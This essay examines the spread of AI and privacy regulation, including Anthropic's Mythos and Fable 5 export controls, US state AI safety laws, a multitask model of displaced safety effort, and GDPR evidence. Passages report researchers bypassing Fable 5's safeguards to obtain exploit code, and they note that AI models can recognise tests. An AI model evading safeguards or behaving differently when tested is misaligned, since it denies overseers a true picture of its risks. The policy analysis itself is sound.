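Europe also waited months for Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, but for mostly different reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit security flaws better than people. The company gave an early version to a small group of mainly American organisations so that they could repair their systems, and Semafor noted that the group included no EU bodies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to a later version, Mythos 5, in September, three months after selected partners, according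 to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

No European rule appears to have kept Anthropic's Mythos model out of Europe. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic justified the limited release by the danger of misuse. After Anthropic offered ENISA access, the two had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. US export controls then shut off Mythos 5 for everyone in mid-June. Anthropic restored it to some American organisations at the end of the month, but was still coordinating with the US government about partners abroad.

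The AI Act may have shortened ENISA's wait for Mythos 5. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson said in the spring that the EU would secure access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. ENISA was testing the model by September, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Under the same law, OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, so the difference must come largely from the companies and their models. ENISA still did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

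### A worldwide restriction by government order

The export controls of June 2026 restricted a frontier model worldwide without any market pull. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

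Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This is an extreme case of non-divisibility, because a rule the government wrote for foreigners became a rule for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models had done the same in its own tests. Those that wrote the exploit included its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order took Fable 5 away from its users while leaving the same capability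 available elsewhere.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

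Anthropic then offered the model globally, and its announcement mentions no exemption from the new filter for any country. Developers can usually apply a filter in some countries and not others, but this one apparently applied worldwide because of what American officials wanted.

A developer can avoid a European rule by leaving Europe, though it would lose business there, but it can't easily leave the country where it has its offices and staff. The US government was also able to impose and withdraw the restriction within three weeks, without a new statute. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The GovAI researchers suggest that American security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

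### What New York and Illinois copied from California

The clearest copying of laws has happened between American states. The table compares the main provisions of the three statutes.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Yearly revenue above which most duties apply | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
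| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state on risks from internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Detailed | None | Ban on retaliation, without California's rules on legal fees and burden of proof |
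| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The first five rows are California's template, which the other two states adopted almost unchanged, along with its definition of catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protection was weakened in the process, so an engineer who reports a danger in New York has less protection under these laws than one in California.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must check whether large developers are complying, which makes it more likely that someone will notice when a company breaks its own safety framework. The audit does not make the framework more demanding, because the developer still writes it, and a company that promises little could pass every audit.

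The Illinois audit could affect users outside the state even if no other state copies it. A developer that uses one safety process worldwide would have that process audited, unless federal law overrides the state's before 2028. No developer has yet gone through one of these audits, so it is too early to say what they will find or whether companies will change anything in response.

De jure spread in the United States has so far been literally a California effect, with other states following California's law much more closely than the EU's. Their threshold for computing power is ten times the EU's. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", the terms on which California's duties depend, have no direct counterpart in the EU law.

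### What other governments adopted

Outside the United States, governments have adopted the EU's terms more than its obligations. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty "middle powers", including the EU. These are jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still influence how companies sell and use the models. They looked for four kinds of provision: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded which of these each jurisdiction had and which it lacked, up to 30 July 2026.

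Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in nonbinding guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

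Where binding duties exist, they usually fall on businesses that use or sell AI, and agencies that already regulated those businesses for other reasons supervise compliance. Prohibitions dealt with what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. A ban on a particular use lets a government punish a user who plans an attack with a model, but it doesn't require the developer to check beforehand whether the model could help with one.

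Some governments in the sample may go further. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding obligations for providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, is more sceptical about the EU's influence. One of its researchers found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, and described Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the Act, as the exception among governments.

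Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions' rules have become similar in form but not in legal force. Even this similarity may not come from copying the EU. As a result, the EU and a few American states still impose nearly all the binding safety duties that developers face outside China. A worldwide default for frontier models therefore depends mainly on what companies choose to do.

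### Developers that the default may not reach

That choice matters most for the Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Act applies to these developers when they place a model on the EU market, but few have responded. The AI Accountability Lab found only one training-data summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the other Chinese providers that had recently released models, and cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable to the larger American models.

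Market pull is weak when a company gives its model away. The company may earn little in Europe, so it has less to lose by ignoring European rules. If it withdraws from the market, Europeans can keep using the copies they have already downloaded. The American state laws have a further gap because they exempt developers below a revenue threshold from most of the duties, however capable their models are.

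Open-weight models also limit how much other developers' compliance can achieve. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove the filters around it, and may be able to train away its refusals. Semafor puts Chinese open models less than twelve months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If that is right, a filter that every signatory of the Code applies worldwide would only delay some kinds of attack by about a year, unless Chinese developers also make their models safer or defenders use the time to fix their systems.

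## How naming a risk changes where safety effort goes

Testing for named risks and documenting the results take time that a developer's staff could spend on other hazards. Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces, where paying people for one part of a job can lead them to neglect the rest.

When a job has several parts, rewarding one of them also changes how people divide their attention among all of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests measured and drop creative thinking and writing, which were not tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

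### A named risk and an unnamed one

Suppose that a law names risk A and leaves out risk B. A developer puts effort *x* into A and effort *y* into B. It gains *a* from each unit of effort on A, including the fines it avoids. It gains *b* from each unit of effort on B, because customers, reporters and its own staff care about B even though the law doesn't mention it. The effort costs

½(*x*² + *y*² + 2γ*xy*)

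where γ is a number between −1 and 1. If γ is positive, work on A makes work on B more expensive, for instance because the same few experts do both. If γ is negative, work on A makes work on B cheaper.

The developer chooses *x* and *y* to make *ax* + *by* minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either risk costs exactly what it earns:

*a* = *x* + γ*y*

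*b* = *y* + γ*x*

Putting *y* = *b* − γ*x* into the upper equation gives *a* = *x* + γ*b* − γ²*x*. Solving that for *x*, and then doing the same for *y*, gives

*x* = (*a* − γ*b*) / (1 − γ²)

*y* = (*b* − γ*a*) / (1 − γ²)

A higher *a* always increases effort on A. It reduces effort on B if γ is positive and increases it if γ is negative. The table shows what happens when *b* stays at 1 and a new law raises *a* from 1 to 1.5.

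| γ | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

*Displacement* is the fall in effort on B when γ is 0.5, and *spillover* is the rise when γ is −0.5.

The law can reduce total harm even if it displaces effort from B. When γ is 0.5, A gains 0.67 units of effort and B loses 0.33. If each unit of effort on A prevents an amount of harm *p*, and each unit on B prevents *q*, total harm falls as long as *q* is less than twice *p*. In general, B loses γ times what A gains, so the law increases total harm only if *q*/*p* is greater than 1/γ. When γ is 0.8, that limit is 1.25. As γ approaches 1, the developer is close to dividing a fixed amount of work between the two risks, and the law helps only if A is the better use of the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on this extreme case.

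These sums treat every unit of effort on a risk as equally useful. Early tests for a hazard probably find more than later ones, so *q* is likely to rise as developers neglect B. A large displacement could therefore do more damage than the formula implies.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's own remedy is to weaken the reward. If legislators could set *a* exactly, and counted the developer's costs as well as the harm, the best value would be

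*a* = *p* − γ(*q* − *b*)

which adapts a formula they derive for a second task that nobody can measure. Let *p* and *q* both be 2 and *b* be 1, so that developers have too little reason to work on B. The best *a* is then 1.5 when γ is 0.5, and 2.5 when γ is −0.5. Lawmakers should push less hard on a named risk if it draws people away from a neglected one, and harder if the work helps with both.

### Scarce staff and shared tools

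Safety staff are scarce, which makes γ more likely to be positive. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, counts about 373 of them among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The figure is rough because nobody has defined what counts as safety work. But if it is approximately right, a law that needs fifty specialists in biological weapons tests would take a noticeable share of the available staff.

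Computing power also limits safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggests that containing more autonomous models may now take substantial computing resources. Every test that a law requires uses chips that could otherwise run a different test or train the next model, and a company may prefer to take them from training.

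Other safety work serves many purposes. Someone who steals a model can use it for a biological attack, for fraud or for something no legislator thought of, so guarding the model reduces all of these risks. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 applies one security standard to misuse through weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member. The standard includes background checks, teams that look for dangerous insiders, and round-the-clock incident response. Systems for monitoring users and reporting incidents can also detect hazards they were not built for.

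American hospitals provide an example of spillover outside AI. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, introduced penalties for hospitals where too many patients with certain conditions had to return within 30 days. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* found that after Medicare announced the penalties, readmissions for those conditions began falling faster, by about 0.4 percentage points a year. Readmissions for other conditions fell too, though by less. A hospital that learns to plan discharges better has little reason to do so only for patients with the penalized conditions. But the faster decline stopped once the penalties had begun, and other changes in health care may explain part of it.

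For frontier developers, γ probably differs between pairs of risks and changes over time. In the months after a law takes effect, a company has to comply mostly with its existing staff. Over a few years, it can hire more people and automate the tests, so displacement should be worst soon after a rule spreads.

### How developers divide their safety work

Before any frontier law applied, AI companies' published safety research covered some topics much more than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about getting better human feedback for training, 24% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and 11% were about testing for dangerous capabilities. The companies had published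 nothing on controlling a model they could not trust, or on hazards from interactions between AI systems.

Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product as incentives behind such choices. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive, so a company would pay for some of it even if it didn't care about safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found another gap in 1,178 papers from five companies and six universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial advice. Their data end in March 2025, so the EU and state laws can hardly have caused this neglect.

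Publications are a poor guide to what the laws have changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from across the field, published between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training accounted for 72% of them. Biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, deception and control together accounted for 1.3%, although all four laws name help with biological weapons as a risk. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers often have good reasons not to publish such work, since it could help an attacker.

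Harmful manipulation is a better test because the EU's Code of Practice named it soon after one large developer stopped testing for it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped testing new models for their power to persuade in April 2025. It planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring users after release. At the time, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the draft Code had made tests for disinformation voluntary. The final Code, published that July, named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

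In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A representative told Axios that the company had built a new set of evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study that randomly assigned people to different conditions, some with an AI told to steer them, and measured changes in their attitudes and behavior. This work on a named risk began soon after the Code appeared, but the timing doesn't establish that the Code caused it. The company attributed its update to experience with earlier versions and talks with outside experts.

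OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet the EU and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It divides the other three into tiers of increasing danger but has no tiers for manipulation. It calls the work on manipulation exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which may be correct because researchers find persuasion hard to measure in advance. Naming the same risk coincided with a large experiment at the other company, but with little more than a heading at OpenAI.

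The most detailed evidence about people's time comes from inside Anthropic, whose voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had tied stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision in 2026, gives a personal account of the results in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy set a public goal of protecting against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, in requests about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers then prioritized filters that detect such requests, and staff across the company had to build the filters into products, reduce their cost and handle customer complaints. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this protection without something like the policy, but he is unsure that the protection deserved so much effort.

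In security, where spillover seems most likely, a narrow target may have drawn effort away from broader work. The policy led staff to concentrate on preventing theft of the model, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's network. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic may therefore have underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, many small improvements that would help against a wide range of threats. He also warns that compliance can divert safety-minded employees from what should be their top priorities. These are the judgments of one insider who was arguing for a looser policy, and he gives no count of staff or hours.

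Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance frameworks separate from their own safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand it to cover every obligation. Google DeepMind uses one framework for both, which the GovAI staff member tentatively prefers. Separate documents could protect a company's own priorities from a badly chosen list of risks in law. They could also make it easier to treat a risk named in law as paperwork, because a different document guides daily work.

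### When the score improves but safety doesn't

So far, this section has assumed that effort on A, the named risk, is a real attempt to reduce it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating, which raised their scores without teaching them anything.

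People can also weaken a measure without cheating. When the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for advising patients to stop smoking, doctors recorded giving that advice more often. In *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, Coleman (2010) argues there is strong evidence that the payments achieved nothing else, though a regulator who saw only the records would have thought the policy had worked.

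Suppose a rule requires a developer to report how often its AI model refuses a set of dangerous biology questions. The developer trains the model on similar questions and raises the refusal rate from 60% to 95%. If the rate rose only from 60% to 65% on reworded versions of the questions, most of the increase in the reported score does not reflect a greater tendency to refuse dangerous questions. Carmakers have programmed diesel engines to recognise official tests, and AI models can sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to.

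Goodhart's law makes displacement more harmful. In the example with γ at 0.5, effort on A rises by 0.67 and effort on B falls by 0.33. If half of the additional effort on A improves only the score, the real gain on A is also 0.33. The safety law then increases total harm if a unit of effort on B prevents more harm than a unit on A. If all the additional effort on A were effective, a unit on B would have to prevent more than twice as much harm for the total to increase.

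The consequences attached to a danger threshold can also distort how a company interprets its test results. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company might have had to pause development if it decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but thinks the company made no unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the reasons for revising the policy and notes that it could have given a misleading picture of the risk. The test results were inconclusive enough for such pressure to affect their interpretation. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high.

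Measures don't always fail in this way. In the hospital study, researchers checked for an obvious trick: keeping returning patients "under observation" without formally admitting them, so that they would not count as readmissions. When they counted these stays as well, the change in the trend was almost the same, at 0.39 percentage points a year instead of 0.41. They could check because someone had recorded the stays separately. A regulator of frontier models needs a similar check, such as tests that the developer has not seen.

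### Gaps that spread with a rule's legal form

A rule's legal form also affects which harms get attention, and the form spreads along with the rule's list of risks. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) makes this argument about the EU AI Act and fundamental rights. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to harmonise the internal market and borrowed the form of its product safety laws.

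Product safety law treats a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This works for a toy that may choke a child, but it is much harder to apply to unfair treatment by an official, or to a practice that harms each person very little but affects millions. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies have to turn them into technical specifications. In doing so they interpret people's rights, usually without public debate.

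Almada and Radu expect the gap to spread by both routes. Companies, customers and the public may assume that a product that meets a famously strict standard is also safe for people's rights. Developers will then give less priority to goals that don't fit the form, and may notice the harm only afterwards. Other governments could add laws on rights, but those with few technical experts may copy the Act as it is. They consider this less likely than the spread through companies. They also describe how the EU pressed the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, to bring its planned AI treaty closer to the Act, which would have weakened an alternative that started from rights.

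This is a prediction from legal texts, written before the Act was final, and it includes no data on what companies did. Almada and Radu also grant that the form has advantages, since companies know how to work with it and regulators have decades of experience enforcing it. It probably fits catastrophic risks better than it fits rights, because safety law has always dealt with harms like mass death and damage. Even for catastrophic risks, multiplying probability by severity is difficult when the event has never happened and nobody knows its probability.

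The state laws set their own numerical thresholds for the harm from a single incident. OpenAI's framework includes almost the same thresholds in its definition of systemic risk. The company uses that document in Europe as well as in California, so it explains its handling of risk to Europeans partly in American wording. This wording doesn't limit all of OpenAI's safety work, because the definition is open-ended and the company's separate Preparedness Framework can use other definitions.

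### Why an imperfect list may still help

The case against a list of named risks is weaker if developers would have neglected the unnamed risks anyway. Without a law, developers don't divide their effort according to expected harm. The research from before 2025 suggests that they favor work that also improves the product or their reputation. A list can correct this if it names an important risk that customers don't pay developers to reduce. Help with biological weapons is a plausible example, since ordinary customers gain little from a filter against it and some find the filter annoying.

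Anthropic's experience supports this argument. Anthropic says its named thresholds led it to build more accurate filters for dangerous content, which it switched on in May 2025 and has improved since. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and some companies added similar filters. Anthropic has an interest in describing its policy as influential, but Karnofsky, who is much more critical of the old policy, agrees that it led to the filters.

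Lists seem to work best when their targets are demanding but achievable. Karnofsky contrasts the filters with a later goal in the same policy, protecting models against theft by the most capable governments. The company had no realistic way to reach that goal within a few years. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. The goal created little urgency and gave them an incentive to doubt that their models were dangerous.

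Legislators may also reward the wrong things, even when experts have drawn up the list. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no relationship between what English family doctors could earn for a treatment and the lives and years of healthy life it would save. If the rewards for named AI risks are equally arbitrary, a developer can respond to all of them and still leave the most valuable work undone.

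Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured work to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first kind of work doesn't tempt anyone to neglect the second. For frontier AI, developers could handle the named risks while governments, charities and universities pay for research on the unnamed ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that some neglected research, such as work on hazards from interacting AI systems, may progress slowly without money or effort from outside the companies. Dividing the work is harder for problems that appear only when people use a model, because the companies hold nearly all the records of that use, as Strauss and colleagues point out.

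## What the GDPR spread and what it protected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, so researchers have had time to measure many of its effects. It requires a company to have a legal ground, such as the person's consent or the company's "legitimate interests", to collect or use personal data. The company may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and people can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data. The preamble lists harms that misuse of personal data can cause, including discrimination, identity theft, fraud, financial loss and damage to reputation.

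The GDPR's highest fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maximum before the GDPR ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. The law covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that target or monitor people there, so a website outside the EU with no European audience does not have to comply.

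### Different terms for Americans and Europeans

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) checked how many other companies had done the same, using the privacy policies of 693 popular websites from November 2017 to October 2019. On the 357 sites aimed at Americans, the average policy grew by 17% between April and July 2018, compared with 60% on the European sites.

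A longer policy doesn't necessarily give anyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also used a hand-coded sample of 150 of the American sites. Coders compared each policy with nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users they can have their data deleted. By October 2018, 52 of the sites met more than half of these requirements for European users, but only 10 did for Americans. The average site met about three requirements for Europeans and one for Americans.

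Companies treated Europeans and other users differently. Amazon rewrote its policies for Germany and the UK but not for the United States. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but it reserved several rights for Europeans. Airbnb at first let any user ask for deletion, then limited this to "certain jurisdictions" in January 2019. Even Facebook was inconsistent, requiring Europeans to switch facial recognition on while turning it on automatically for many Americans.

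Frankenreiter doubts that cost explains why some companies gave all users the same rights. If a second standard was too expensive, small sites should have been the most likely to use a single standard, because large sites can spread the fixed cost over more users. But among the 70 sites that strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to give everyone the same rights. A site's share of EU visitors made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the protections, probably because their customers worry about privacy. In the cost formula for spread, *c* may have been negative for these companies.

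Seventy sites is a small sample, and other researchers disagree. In another hand-coded comparison, 75% of firms used the same policy for their American and European websites, which the researchers thought fitted the cost explanation. Policies like Pinterest's may explain part of the disagreement, since a single policy can contain two sets of rights.

### What happened to trackers

About every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018, Peukert and colleagues counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted. When someone opens a web page, it usually also contacts other companies' servers, which supply advertisements, count visitors or play videos. These companies can use the contact to collect data about the visitor, especially if they set a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same device later. The table gives the study's estimates of the change immediately after the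 GDPR took effect.

| Website based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside EU | Outside EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row is evidence of de facto spread, though the effect was small and brief. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly one domain fewer for every three sites. By November the sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Some owners may have complied out of caution, because in 2018 it was unclear which foreign sites the law covered. Peukert and colleagues also had no comparable group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so they can't be certain that it caused the whole drop.

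Their results are compatible with Frankenreiter's because the two studies measured different things. A company can easily limit a legal right to some users, for instance by asking where people live before deleting their data. But removing an advertising service from a web page affects every visitor, unless the company maintains two versions of the page. Frankenreiter acknowledges that a study of privacy policies can miss such changes. The average across tens of thousands of sites could also drop slightly even if many companies changed nothing outside Europe.

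### Privacy laws in other countries

Privacy laws have spread widely across countries, but the GDPR's protections have spread much less widely through companies. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counts 172 countries with such laws by March 2025, with an average of 5.4 new ones a year since 2020. Simpson's later *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* finds that 179 of 240 jurisdictions have data protection frameworks, and that those 179 have about 80% of the world's population.

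These totals cover every kind of data protection law, including some much older than the GDPR. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The number of GDPR-style laws is smaller and depends on how closely a law must resemble the GDPR to count. CEPA's map of the GDPR's spread covers 38 countries outside the United States and the European Economic Area, where the GDPR itself applies. Even that number is high, because it includes countries such as Australia and Russia, whose laws differ from the GDPR in important ways.

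Some laws that closely copy the GDPR have little force. According to CEPA, Zambia's GDPR-inspired law lacks fines and an independent regulator. Indonesia had still not set up its supervisory body in mid-2025, and Egyptian authorities have hardly implemented their country's law.

The EU also gave other governments a reason to copy the GDPR. Personal data can flow freely from the EU only to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate. South Korea amended its data protection law in 2020 and then obtained this status. A government that copies the AI Act's rules for frontier models gets no comparable reward, which may help explain why so few have copied them.

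### Less tracking, and a great many banners

Where the GDPR applied, it reduced some data collection. Peukert and colleagues found that the total number of outside domains soon resumed its long rise, but the use of domains that set cookies stayed lower. Technology vendors that had disclosed collecting personal data also lost about 6% of their client websites, relative to other vendors. These figures measure how much data companies could collect, not how many cases of fraud or discrimination the law prevented.

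More recent measurements found a larger difference between Europe and elsewhere. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study that opened the same popular websites from ten countries. The 525 sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from the EU. Most of the reduction occurred in the two jurisdictions where regulators bring cases.

The same result is evidence against the expectation that European privacy standards would become the world's. If these companies had applied their European practices everywhere, visitors from Brazil or India would have encountered about as few trackers as visitors from Germany. The sites can evidently tell visitors apart by location and track some of them less. The GDPR protected Europeans partly by making companies build this ability, which then made it easier to withhold the protection from others.

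Consent banners are the GDPR's most visible result, although the duty to ask before placing cookies comes from an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR set stricter conditions for valid consent and much larger fines. In the months around when the GDPR took effect, the share of popular European websites with a cookie notice rose from about 46% to 62%.

Most banners that researchers examined did not offer a fair choice. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected 680 banners from the most popular websites in the UK, all made with one of the five leading consent tools. They checked whether users had to take a clear action to consent, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the banners met all three conditions. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from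 a banner's opening page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

A company with such a banner can show a regulator millions of recorded consents, many of which people gave because of where a button was placed. Decarolis and Firullo similarly find, in *Unlocking growth*, that the GDPR as a whole improved transparency but gave people only part of the expected benefit, because they tire of consent requests and struggle to use their rights. They also blame national authorities for interpreting the law in different ways. Defenders of the GDPR can reply that an unfair banner breaks the law, so the fault lies with enforcement. That is largely right, and the ten-country comparison supports it, but a rule is hard to enforce when a regulator has to inspect millions of banners.

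### Fewer vendors and fewer apps

The GDPR may also have helped the largest technology companies. A website can share legal responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so cautious owners have a reason to keep well-known vendors and drop obscure ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tested this on more than 27,000 top websites. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer technology vendors for EU visitors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

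Peukert and colleagues found a much smaller increase in concentration, of 1.7%. They followed more websites, including less popular ones, over a longer period. Their measure squares each company's market share in percent and adds up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The market scored 951 before the GDPR, and Google's share of 29.68% accounted for 881 of those points. Google's share then rose by 0.27 percentage points, which adds

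29.95² − 29.68² ≈ 16

and the whole index rose by 16. Google gained share even though about 2.6% fewer websites used its services, because its competitors lost more. Three of the five biggest winners sold data security or consent tools, so the rule also created business for companies that help others comply.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated that consumers' long-run benefit from the app market fell by about a third.

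Critics of this conclusion can point out that the law was probably intended to remove some of the lost apps. A free torch app that makes money by selling its users' location is the kind of product it was supposed to discourage. Many other apps that disappeared had few users. Janssen and colleagues' estimate also measures what consumers lost because of the law without subtracting the value of better privacy.

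The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, and halving the number of launches also removes some that people would have valued. A complete assessment would require knowing how many of the missing apps would have misused data, which researchers can't observe because those apps were never launched.

Higher concentration and fewer apps are harms to the market, but they don't show whether companies neglected other dangers while they worked on privacy, which is what displacement means in the model of risks A and B. Peukert and colleagues cite one study that comes closer to showing displacement, in which AI start-ups moved some of their limited resources to GDPR compliance. Frankenreiter, on the other hand, mentions an argument that the internal procedures the GDPR requires may have made companies more aware of privacy in general, including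 for customers outside Europe. That would be spillover, but within the same kind of risk.

### Italy and ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal ground for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes that the Garante accepted for the time being.

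| Who got the change | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A public notice about the use of personal data in training; a fuller privacy policy; a setting that keeps new conversations out of training |
| People in Europe | A form for objecting to the use of their data in training, open even to people who had never used ChatGPT |
| Users in Italy | A page on which returning users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's permission |

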